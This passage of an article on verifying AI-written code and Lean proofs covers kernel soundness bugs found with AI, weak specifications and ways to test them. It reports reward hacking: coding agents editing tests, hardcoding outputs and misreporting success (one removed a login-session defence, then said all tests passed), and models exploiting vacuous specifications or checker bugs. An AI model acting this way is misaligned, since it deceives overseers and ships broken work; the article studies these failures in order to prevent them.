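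The third step catches an agent that redefines "sorted" as a condition no array meets. It works less well when the agent has to write some of the definitions, and in program search the program is one of them. Comparator lets a challenge leave a definition open and then checks that the agent's version has the right name and type. The documentation warns that agents can often exploit this freedom. In its example, the agent must give a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the expected answer is "true" or "false". The agent can instead repeat the hypothesis, since every statement is equivalent to itself. A person or another program therefore has to examine the agent's definitions.

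Comparator still depends on the kernel it uses. It can also run a second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. An invalid proof then has to pass both kernels to be accepted.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

Proof assistants had soundness bugs long before anyone could use language models to look for them. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions earlier ones in Isabelle and many other systems. In 2026, people began to find them with AI. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel, and several discoveries in Lean followed.

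The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no placeholders, and both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

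Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained what had happened in a postmortem, which is quoted at length in forum user skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel had left out a check on certain complicated data definitions. Nanoda performed this check, but the older version had an unrelated bug elsewhere, and the false proof relied on both bugs. The Lean bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported the bug. The developers proposed a fix within an hour and released it the same day.

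Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug about a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model had seen the nanoda report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the Lean bug also affected comparator, and advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Checking a proof with two kernels gives much less protection if one has a publicly known bug.

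Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It could cause harm only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that such code already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, because Comparator keeps the agent's code away from the kernel.

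These discoveries led to a wider review. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, includes five definite soundness fixes, two of them for the bugs Hulin and Kumar found. Two of the five bugs could also make comparator accept an invalid proof unless the user ran another kernel such as nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) followed on 21 August with more kernel and runtime fixes.

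Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three further faults that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. All three required deliberately constructed input. Together with the Collatz bug, they show how far nanoda's mistakes overlap with those of the official kernel:

| Fault in Lean | Did nanoda have it too? |
|---|---|
| Missing check on some data definitions (the Collatz bug) | No, but older versions had a different bug |
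| Answers that could depend on earlier queries | No, nanoda rejected both known exploits |
| Missing check on the type of an expression | Yes |
| Memory counter that could overflow | No, the fault affected only kernels built on Lean's runtime software |

The third fault shows that separately written programs can make the same mistake, and the risk is greater if one is based on the other. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the Collatz bug because it copies the official kernel's handling of these data definitions. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* therefore warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation".

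If two kernels each missed one invalid proof in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would miss only one in a million. This estimate doesn't hold for an automated search that can run both kernels, because it can look for the rare proofs that both accept. It can also combine separate bugs in one proof, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did.

The number of available kernels is growing. The website Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, some of them versions of the same checker, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, C# and COBOL. Nine entries accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, but the official kernel of Lean 4.35.0 and the current nanoda rejected them all. The official kernel also accepted all 150 valid proofs, and nanoda accepted 148. Both kernels are therefore now free of the known faults,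 though unknown ones may remain.

Proving the kernel correct could provide more assurance. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports machine-checked proofs about parts of such a checker, and this work exposed a soundness bug that the developers then fixed. As of September 2026, the difficult data definitions behind the Collatz bug were among the last parts without a proof.

### Weak checkers and wrong specifications

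Proof checkers may be a weak point. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight faults that could have allowed proofs of false statements, and people had used AI to find at least five of them. The checker also matters more now because developers train language models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, so an invalid proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one.

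This is the main worry of Max, one of two specialists who announced a bet in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* in September 2026. He expects training to produce language models that cheat, as it has in other settings, and fears that a model trained to defeat both the kernel and its reviewers could fool many people. Max wins the $256 bet if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator and is found to be flawed only after experienced Lean programmers have discussed it for at least 48 hours.

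Thomas, who writes and reviews extensions for Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks people will notice quickly. To exploit a bug, an agent usually has to use unusual commands that reviewers can search for. Reviewers can also load the exported proof into a clean copy of Lean, without running the agent's code, and inspect it with many tools. For example, if somebody writes out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel.

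Thomas acknowledges that this kind of review is difficult for huge proofs, where a small trick is hard to find. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has about 17 million lines. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Nobody can read such a proof in full, so confidence has to come from the kernels, and having several in different languages strengthens it.

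For most work, the evidence supports the view that kernel bugs are a small risk compared with wrong specifications. The September faults needed input that ordinary Lean code doesn't produce, whereas wrong specifications turn up in routine work. In Wang and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the files that Verus accepted passed all the checks on their specifications.

Kernel bugs are also easier to recover from than wrong specifications. Once the developers have fixed a kernel, anyone can use it to recheck all their old proofs. In the Arena's tests, rechecking Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of computing time and the fastest checker about one minute. To correct a wrong specification, somebody has to notice the error, work out what the specification should have been, and often write a new program and proof.

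Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't show that its statement means what it should. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof in Lean. De Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante that the proof had passed checks by members of the Lean community, who used verifiers they had built themselves. Yet Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians were still discussing whether the proof answered the original question. The max-wins condition in the bet covers both proofs that exploit a bug and proofs of a subtly wrong statement.

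Even so, the kernel risk is small only if people run the checks. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts within days, but a false proof about an ordinary program may attract nobody. Running Comparator and a current second kernel takes little compute compared with searching for the proof. Using the second kernel only for the final decision also helps, because the search can't adjust its proofs to get past a kernel whose verdicts it never receives.

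Ordinary tests can also catch errors that proof checkers miss. If a test shows that a verified program returns a result its specification forbids, something in the trusted base must be wrong, even if every kernel accepted the proof.

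## How a search satisfies a weak specification without doing the job

A human programmer usually knows what a program is for and so avoids absurd solutions that an incomplete specification allows, such as an absolute-value function that always returns 0. An automated search succeeds when it finds any program the checker accepts, so a gap in the specification that would be harmless with a human programmer can lead the search to return a wrong program.

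Language models infer some of what a program is meant to do from names and descriptions. This helps less when developers train the models, or choose among their programs, using only the verifier's verdict.

### How often an accepted program is wrong

Suppose a search draws candidates at random. One in a million is right, and one in 10,000 is wrong but meets the specification anyway. Among 100 million candidates, we would expect about 100 right programs and 10,000 wrong ones that pass. An accepted program is therefore wrong 99% of the time, even though every proof is valid. In general:

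```
r = share of candidates that are right
w = share of candidates that are wrong but meet the specification
share of accepted programs that are wrong = w / (r + w)
```

Running the search for longer does not help, because ten times as many candidates produce ten times as many accepted programs of both kinds. A stricter specification does help, because it lowers w. With r fixed at one in a million, the results are:

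| Wrong but accepted | Accepted programs that are wrong | Average number of candidates until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1% | 990,000 |

The last column shows that the search takes 100 times as long with the stricter specification, because it no longer stops at wrong answers that are easy to find. A search that succeeds much faster than expected may therefore have found a gap in the specification.

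This calculation assumes that the search draws each candidate independently and keeps the first one that passes. Many searches prefer short programs, and a program that skips the work is often shorter than one that does it. If a search tries candidates from shortest to longest, r and w no longer matter. It will return a wrong program every time if any wrong program that passes is shorter than every right one.

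A preference for speed can have a similar effect. Suppose only 1% of accepted programs are wrong, but these are faster than all the right ones. A search that collects 100 accepted programs and keeps the fastest will return a wrong one 63% of the time. With 1,000 accepted programs, this rises to more than 99.99%, so searching longer makes a wrong result more likely.

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning violate the assumption in another way, because each success makes similar programs more likely to be generated. If wrong programs succeed first, their variants can crowd out other programs.

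### Patches that delete the problem

Research on automatic program repair provides real figures for r and w. GenProg, an evolutionary repair tool, changes a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, which act as a specification covering only a few inputs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, RSRepair and AE. Most of the reported patches did not give the right outputs even on the tests, but errors in the evaluation software had caused them to be counted as passing. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality.

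It is easy to see how a deletion can pass. Suppose an image viewer crashes while reading the colour table of certain files:

```
before:  read_colours(file); draw(file)
after:   draw(file)
test:    the program opens the file without crashing
```

The patched program no longer crashes, but it may draw every image in the wrong colours. Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only delete functionality, to see how much the more elaborate searches added. According to *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier tools. Deleting code is occasionally the right repair, and the other tools rarely found anything better.

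A year later, Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the correct and wrong patches available to two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, for 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs. The search spaces they studied contained no correct patch for 45 of the defects, and at most one for most of the others. Wrong patches that passed all the tests were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For the programming language PHP, whose test suite had about ten times as many tests as any other program's, they were typically only tens of times as common.

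Drawing patches at random would therefore almost always have produced a wrong one, but the tools did much better because they ordered their candidates. Prophet learned from successful human patches which kinds of changes programmers tend to make, and tried similar changes first. The standard search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects, and Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of them. SPR, which used hand-written rules to order its candidates, did this for 11. So a search's preferences can also help if they reflect how programmers solve problems.

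When repair tools could try more kinds of change, the possible patches included correct ones for more defects, but the tools often produced fewer correct repairs. They had more candidates to test in the same time, and they were more likely to find a wrong patch that passed the tests before they reached the right one.

Today's coding agents can exploit tests too. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) studies tasks whose tests contradict the written description. No correct program can pass such tests, so r is zero and every accepted program is wrong. Earlier work found that agents commonly edit the tests or write the expected outputs into the program instead of reporting the conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham report an 81% rate of such cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. One task required the agent to preserve a defence against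 stolen login sessions, but the agent removed it and then reported that all tests passed.

### Gaps in formal specifications

Formal specifications cover every allowed input, so a program cannot pass by memorising a few expected outputs. It can still pass if the formula itself requires too little. The simplest case is a postcondition that a trivial program meets, such as sorting specification A, which a program can satisfy by always returning the empty list. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found this problem while training a language model to write Dafny programs. One task was a puzzle about packing cowbells, and its specification allowed this solution:

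```
precondition:   the input is valid
program:        result := 0
postcondition:  result ≥ 0
```

The model's reward depended on whether Dafny verified its programs. During training, its average reward on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but many of the programs that passed were very short, and the model's answers became more and more alike. Tan examined the answers to only five tasks in detail, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from weak specifications.

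Some of the other specifications contained the answer. For a task about the area of a farm, the specification defined a function that calculated the required number, and the model's program just called it. This is a problem in training, because the model gets a reward for copying a formula instead of learning to write programs, though it is harmless for somebody who only wants the right area.

A precondition that no input satisfies is more dangerous, because it removes every requirement at once. The conflict can be hard to see when each condition looks reasonable:

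```
precondition:   a has 5 elements, all different, each a whole number from 0 to 3
program:        return 17
postcondition:  the result is the sum of a
```

There are only four whole numbers from 0 to 3, so no input can meet a precondition that requires five different elements in that range. The verifier therefore accepts the program with a vacuous proof, which would be valid for any postcondition. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general rule that a specification admits every behavior if its precondition is always false or its postcondition is always true.

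Vacuous proofs can arise from a single badly chosen type. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of language models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers supplied a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One model translated the step like this:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. Lean can therefore prove the false conclusion from this impossible assumption. If x were a real number, the assumption could hold and the theorem would be false.

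### Premises that a program can make false

People write the precondition, but a postcondition can also contain an "if" whose truth depends on the program. For example:

```
postcondition:  if status = "ok", then output is the sorted input
program:        status := "failed"; output := []
```

An implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. This program makes the first half false on every run, so it meets the postcondition without sorting anything. The precondition may be reasonable, and checking that some input satisfies it would not reveal the problem.

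A contest run by the security company zkSecurity shows how much this can matter when people reward the smallest program that passes. The contest was about zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another of a claim without revealing the secret data that supports it. The software first turns the claim into a system of equations, called a circuit, and smaller circuits take less computation to use. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026) announced the contest in *zk.golf* on 2 July. For each challenge, zkSecurity wrote the specification and the assumptions about the input. Competitors could submit any circuit with a Lean proof that it was correct, and the smallest circuit won.

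A correct circuit had to satisfy two theorems:

```
soundness:     if the equations hold, the result meets the specification
completeness:  if the input meets the assumptions, the equations can be solved
```

Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen explain that soundness alone would favor a circuit with the single equation 1 = 0. This equation never holds, so the circuit is sound for every specification, and it is also about as small as a circuit can be. Completeness rules it out because it requires the equations to be solvable for every valid input.

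Even so, entries by a competitor called QED Audit reportedly took over the leaderboard in July through a loophole. Both theorems are implications, and the entries apparently made their premises false. The exact mechanism is unclear, but an assumption that no input meets would be enough, because both theorems would then be vacuously true and even the equation 1 = 0 would pass. Requiring two theorems that exclude each other's trivial solutions therefore works only if they don't share a premise that can be made false.

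The contest checked proofs with Comparator, which can confirm that a proof establishes the agreed statement but does not determine whether the statement's premises are ever true. The organisers also report that requiring proofs worked well when they had Claude Opus 4.7 shrink a circuit. The model sometimes tried changes that would have made the circuit unsound, failed to prove them and backtracked.

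### Specifications changed by the searcher

A search that can edit the specification doesn't need to find an existing gap, because it can create one. Suppose the task is to find the largest element of a non-empty list:

```
given:     postcondition: result is in a, and no element of a is larger
returned:  postcondition: result is in a
program:   return a[0]
```

Dafny would accept the returned file, which contains a valid proof of a much weaker claim. The searcher could also strengthen the precondition, for example by allowing only lists with one element. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prevent both changes in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* by comparing the specification in every submission with the original. A submission fails this check if the model has weakened, strengthened, removed or added any clause. Another check looks for unproved assumptions.

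The size of the penalty matters as well, because a model in training could otherwise learn that an easier specification pays better than an honest but unfinished proof. Ma and colleagues chose these scores:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
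| Unproved assumption used in the proof | −2 or less |

The model's partial score depends on how many of the required statements it proves. Ma and colleagues fix the list of statements before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding easy ones, such as a loop invariant that is always true. With these rules, the share of unseen tasks the model solved with a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs.

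Software can reliably compare the text of two specifications because this requires no knowledge of what people intended. But the comparison only protects the specification that people supplied. If it was already weak, the model can still satisfy it with a trivial program.

### Systems that write their own specifications

When nobody supplies a specification, there is no original to compare with. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in this situation. Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the model receives a requirement in English, writes a specification, and then writes a program that has to meet it. The researchers keep a hidden list of conditions the specification should include, and software checks how many it covers.

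When each model wrote one specification and one program, 71% of the programs passed verification, but only about 44% both passed and had a specification that covered the whole requirement. In other words, nearly four in ten of the verified programs came with an incomplete specification. One specification in the Python part covered only half of a simple choice:

```
requirement:    return x if flag is true, and y otherwise
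specification:  if flag is true, result = x
```

A program that always returns x would meet this specification. Omitting the other half also makes the proof easier, so a system rewarded only for verification has an incentive to do so.

Qian and colleagues' results show how large this advantage can be. They tried a method in which the model lists the separate conditions in the requirement, writes the specification from that list, and checks it for omissions. With the language model Kimi-K2.7-Code writing in Rust, the specifications' average coverage of the requirement rose from 70% to 76%, but the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Developers who compared the two methods by the number of verified programs would choose the one with the less complete specifications.

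Some of this decline may have other causes, since the new specifications could have been needlessly complicated or too strict. One case in C shows how a sensible addition can defeat a proof. A function adds the number at memory location b to the number at location a:

```
original:  a = old a + old b
added:     b = old b
```

The added line requires b to stay the same. But a and b could refer to the same location, and then changing one changes the other. The verifier timed out on the new line, and a program that had previously passed now failed. The fuller specification showed that the original had not settled whether callers may use the same location for both.

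Better proof search does not make up for a poor specification. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, several rounds of repair raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60, but the number whose specifications also covered the whole requirement rose only from 8 to 11. Most of the newly verified programs therefore had incomplete specifications.

The benchmark freezes each specification once the model has written it, so the model can't delete a difficult condition when the proof gets stuck. The model can still write an easy specification at the start. Kimi-K2.7-Code verified 91 Rust programs with its own specifications and 91 with specifications that people had written, but only 57 of the programs with its own specifications covered the full requirement.

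### Closing a gap for every later candidate

People have to close a gap in a specification only once. After they add the missing condition, the checker applies it to every later candidate, and anyone can use it to recheck programs that passed earlier. A person who reviews the programs directly has to look for the same mistake in each one. The search can also help people find gaps, because a strange program that passes is a concrete example of what the specification permits.

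How much this helps depends on how easily people notice the remaining gaps. Suppose one candidate in a million is right, as before, and the specification has three gaps, which let through one wrong candidate in 10,000, one in a million and one in 100 million. With all three gaps open, 99% of accepted programs are wrong, and a reviewer would probably find a bad one immediately. Closing the largest gap reduces that share to 50%, and closing the next reduces it to 1%. The reviewer would then have to examine about 100 accepted programs, on average, to find one that uses the last gap. If the search selects for speed and the last gap allows faster programs, the search may find that gap long before the reviewer does.

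Closing gaps in specifications can also show that earlier progress was smaller than it seemed. After discovering the weak specifications, Tan had a language model grade 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful and whose solutions were not too easy. In a new training run on these tasks, the average reward on unseen tasks peaked at 24.7%, compared with 58.1% in the original run. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the filter also removed easy tasks, so the difference does not measure the effect of the gaps alone. A larger model that could revise its programs after reading Dafny's error messages later improved its verification rate on the filtered tasks from 9.7% to 31.1%.

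## Testing whether the specification says what was meant

No proof can show that a specification matches the intent behind it, so people can only look for mismatches, and some checks take much less work than others. The checks below start with those that need only the specification. These are best run before the search, because searching with the wrong specification wastes computing time even if the search succeeds.

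### An input that meets the precondition

The quickest check is to write down one input and prove that it satisfies the precondition. If the precondition requires five different whole numbers from 0 to 3, no such input exists, so the attempt would expose the mistake. The input should be typical. If the precondition of a sorting program is "the list is empty", an empty list passes the check, but a program proved correct only for empty lists is useless.

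A solver can also try to prove that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. Wang and colleagues ran both tests on 7,081 files that Verus had accepted. The tests flagged 104 of them, nearly all because the postcondition was always true. For at least 17 of those, the reference specification had the same defect, so comparing the two specifications would not have exposed it.

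Another quick test looks only at which inputs and outputs the formula mentions. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for Dafny, along with other ways of testing specifications. The tool flags sorting specification A because A never mentions the input, and it gives a milder warning when a postcondition covers only part of the output. These warnings led to the discovery of five mistakes in three real verified projects. In Amazon's encryption library, the specifications of the main methods for encrypting and decrypting were so weak that a program could always return a single zero byte and still pass.

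Such mistakes can be expensive. Goldweber and colleagues describe a verified financial program on a blockchain in which part of the specification was vacuous. The program had a flaw that allowed double spending, and reviewers who had read the specification missed it.

These tests can still miss a specification that requires too little. Sorting specification B passes all of them because it mentions both the input and the output, excludes some outputs, and has a precondition that any list satisfies.

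### Right and wrong examples

The next step is to run the specification on examples whose answers people already know. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that has to find the first position of a number in a sorted array. Each of these examples exposes a different faulty specification:

| Example | Correct verdict | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
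| the array [10,20,20,20,30] | valid input | the precondition forbids repeated values |
| the array [3,2,3] | invalid input | the precondition checks only the length |
| 24 in [10,20,20,20,30], result −1 | right output | the postcondition always demands a position |
| 20 in [10,20,20,20,30], result 3 | wrong output | the postcondition allows any position that holds 20 |

A specification also has to be tested on incorrect examples, because a postcondition that is always true accepts every correct one. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore also measures how many altered outputs a specification rejects. On the 581 programming problems in Verus-SpecGym, 77% of the specifications by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex accepted everything they should, but only 58% also rejected the invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

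Wrong outputs are most useful for testing a specification when they are nearly right. Suppose a program should sort [3,1,2]. The wrong output [9,9] satisfies specification A, which requires only that the output be in order, but not B, which also requires it to contain the same values as the input. The wrong output [1,2,2,3] satisfies both, so it shows that both are too weak. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) therefore makes small changes to the right output as well as trying random outputs. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues took many of their examples from the programming website Codeforces, where competitors look for inputs that break each other's programs.

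Language models can help write the examples, but they often get the expected outputs wrong. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write tests in one attempt, without extended reasoning. The tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. But the models chose useful inputs: after the researchers replaced the wrong expected outputs with those of a reference program, the tests still caught 94% of the wrong programs. So letting the language model choose the inputs and getting the outputs from a person or a trusted program is safer.

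Even a single example can be hard to check, because a computer cannot always run a formula. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models prove in Rocq that specifications accept the right examples. Only 46 of the 164 specifications by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed every test. But the language models could prove all the right examples for at most 50 of the 164 specifications that experts had written for the same tasks, so the low scores partly reflect how hard the proofs were. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues reduce this problem by turning the specification into ordinary code and running it whenever the solver gets no result.

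To find out which faults examples miss, Wang and colleagues took specifications that matched their references and made 943 small changes to them. They then ran their examples on the changed versions:

| Change to the specification | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| precondition excludes valid inputs | 391 of 394 |
| precondition admits invalid inputs | 46 of 62 |
| postcondition allows wrong outputs | 334 of 415 |
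| postcondition forbids right outputs | 0 of 72 |

The result in the last row arose because the right outputs all came from running a reference program, and the researchers kept only those stricter postconditions that a working program still met. Suppose a reference program for binary search always returns the first matching position. Its outputs will all meet a postcondition that demands the first position when any would do, so they can't expose the fault. Collecting outputs from several correct programs that work differently would make such faults easier to find.

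An invalid example is most informative when it breaks exactly one rule. Some of the other faults went undetected because the examples broke several rules at once. In one task, the changed precondition no longer required the length N to be positive, but the specification still rejected every invalid example because each also broke another rule, such as the one that N must match the array's actual length.

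The examples exposed a fault in 23.6% of the specifications in files that Verus accepted. Another 67.1% passed every example, but Verus could prove only 63.2% of these equivalent to their references. The others that passed may contain faults that the examples missed, although a failed proof does not show that they do.

People can also write examples of what should happen in a larger system. Goldweber and colleagues did this for QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. Its specification describes what a dishonest computer can do. The researchers expected such a computer to be able to copy signatures from any message it received, but the specification ruled this out for some kinds of message. When they corrected this, the proof that the computers always agree stopped working. The overly strict rule had hidden the effects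 of another mistake in the specification, which let a dishonest computer use signatures it had never received.

### Two outputs for one input

Examples only test cases that somebody thought of. A solver can search for new ones without knowing the right answer, by looking for an input with two allowed outputs:

```
find x, y1 and y2 such that
    x meets the precondition
    y1 and y2 both meet the postcondition for x
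    y1 ≠ y2
```

For sorting specification B, the solver could return the input [1,0,1] with the outputs [0,0,1] and [0,1,1]. These two outputs show that the specification doesn't fix the number of repeats. No such pair exists for specification C on lists of integers. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes an equivalent test for programs written in the C language. The test calls a function twice with the same input and tries to prove from the specification alone that the results are equal. If the proof fails, the postcondition may be too weak.

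*VeriEquivBench* (2025) gives an example from an existing collection of Dafny programs. A method looks for the first odd number in an array and returns whether it found one and its position. The specification did not restrict the position when the array had no odd number, so for [2,4] it allowed both "not found, position 0" and "not found, position 7". The repaired specification requires the position to equal the array's length when there is no odd number.

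This was a fault only if some caller uses the position when the method finds nothing. The test also flags a specification that lets a binary search return any matching position, or lets a sort put records with equal keys in either order. A person has to decide which of these choices matter.

The test misses a specification that allows exactly one output when that output is wrong. If somebody writes ≥ instead of ≤ in specification C, the only allowed result for each list is in descending order. The test also misses a specification that allows no output, such as the strict version of C for the input [1,0,1]. A correct example exposes both mistakes immediately, so it is best to run the examples first.

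### Bugs planted in the program

When a program and its proof are finished, people can test the specification by making the program wrong on purpose. If the wrong program still passes, the specification is too weak. Here are four wrong sorting programs and the specifications that catch them:

| Wrong program | Example | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns the input unchanged | [2,1] gives [2,1] | caught | caught | caught |
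| returns an empty list | [1] gives [] | missed | caught | caught |
| sorts, but drops duplicates | [1,0,1] gives [0,1] | missed | missed | caught |
| sorts backwards | [1,2] gives [2,1] | caught | caught | caught |

All three specifications require the output to be in order, so they all reject the program that returns its input and the one that sorts backwards. These two bugs are still worth planting because both programs would pass if somebody deleted the order requirement from C and kept only the rule about how often each value occurs.

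Catching all four bugs doesn't show that C is complete. C still sets no limit on running time, and none of these bugs affects only speed.

Software engineers call this method mutation testing and normally use it to find gaps in a set of tests. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) adapted it to specifications in *MutDafny*. Their tool makes 40 kinds of small change to Dafny programs, such as replacing one comparison with another or deleting a statement. They applied it to 794 programs, examined 284 of the changed programs that Dafny still accepted, and found five weak specifications. One program was supposed to collect the elements that two arrays have in common. After the tool deleted the lines that added elements to the result, the program always returned an empty list, and Dafny still accepted it. The team that verified Signal's cryptographic code also put bugs back into it to test the specification.

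Many changed programs pass for harmless reasons. Take the binary search from earlier and make either of these changes:

```
while lo < hi            becomes   while lo ≠ hi
mid := (lo + hi) / 2     becomes   mid := lo
```

The new loop condition has no effect, because lo is never larger than hi. The new midpoint makes the program examine the elements one by one from the left. The program still gives a correct answer, but searching a billion elements can now take a billion iterations instead of 30. It passes verification because the specification doesn't limit the running time, and somebody has to decide whether the specification should.

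A failed proof can be misleading too. Suppose a sorting program has postcondition B, which allows duplicates to be dropped, but one of its loop invariants requires the number of copies of each value to stay the same. If somebody changes the program so that it drops duplicates, the invariant no longer holds and the proof fails. B then seems to rule out the bug, although the changed program satisfies B. To be sure that a specification rules out a bug, one needs an input on which the changed program violates the postcondition.

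*IronSpec* changes the specification instead of the program. For example, it might make a postcondition slightly stricter and run the existing proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program does something that the original specification didn't require. This leaves fewer cases to examine than changing the program would, because specifications are usually shorter and a solver can discard changes that weaken them.

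Goldweber and colleagues found 61 stricter versions of specifications that the programs still met, and only 13 of these reflected freedom that the developers had meant to allow. One of the 61 led to a gap in the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server. A server that always answered certain requests with an error would have met that specification. The researchers found the gap in one or two hours, in code they didn't know well, and the developers confirmed it. Together, all their methods exposed ten specification mistakes across six real systems.

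### Reading the specification

Someone who knows the intent should also read the specification, because a reader can notice a missing requirement that no example or planted bug covers. A specification is usually much shorter than the program and proof, but its meaning can depend on small details. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, the theorem that a continuous function reaches a highest value on certain sets of numbers, such as all numbers from 0 to 1:

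```
right:  there is an x such that, for every y, f(y) ≤ f(x)
wrong:  for every y, there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

The wrong version is true of every function, because x can be the same number as y. Someone specifying a program that finds the maximum of a list could make the same mistake by writing "for every element y, the list contains an element at least as large as y", which looks relevant but is true of every list.

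Readers also need to know the definitions behind the formula. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent translate into Lean a textbook statement that any non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook assumed that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the Lean version left this out. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix without one as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the stated conditions but doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers graded the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

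Writing a specification in a language its users understand can make it easier to read. The Astrogator system does this for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. Astrogator expresses the user's intent in a formal language that resembles English. The user confirms the text, and the system checks a program written by a language model against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%.

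Astrogator's users read the same text that the system checks. An English summary of a Lean or Dafny formula is less reliable, because the language model writing it might repeat the original request instead of describing the formula. A model that hasn't seen the request is less likely to do this, but its summary can still be wrong.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also compare the request with the specification directly. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex check 191 of its own specifications that examples had already shown to be faulty. It approved 49 of them, about a quarter. It may have misinterpreted the task the same way both times, so a different model might do better.

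Language models also struggle to recognise when they don't have enough information. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked models whether mathematical statements in English matched their formal versions, without giving the models the context and assumptions behind the statements. In some cases, it was impossible to tell without that information. The language model Astra identified only 28.2% of these cases.

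False alarms become more of a problem as specifications improve. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of wrong specifications, but also 10% of right ones. These are the results for 1,000 specifications:

| Wrong specifications | Wrong and flagged | Right but flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

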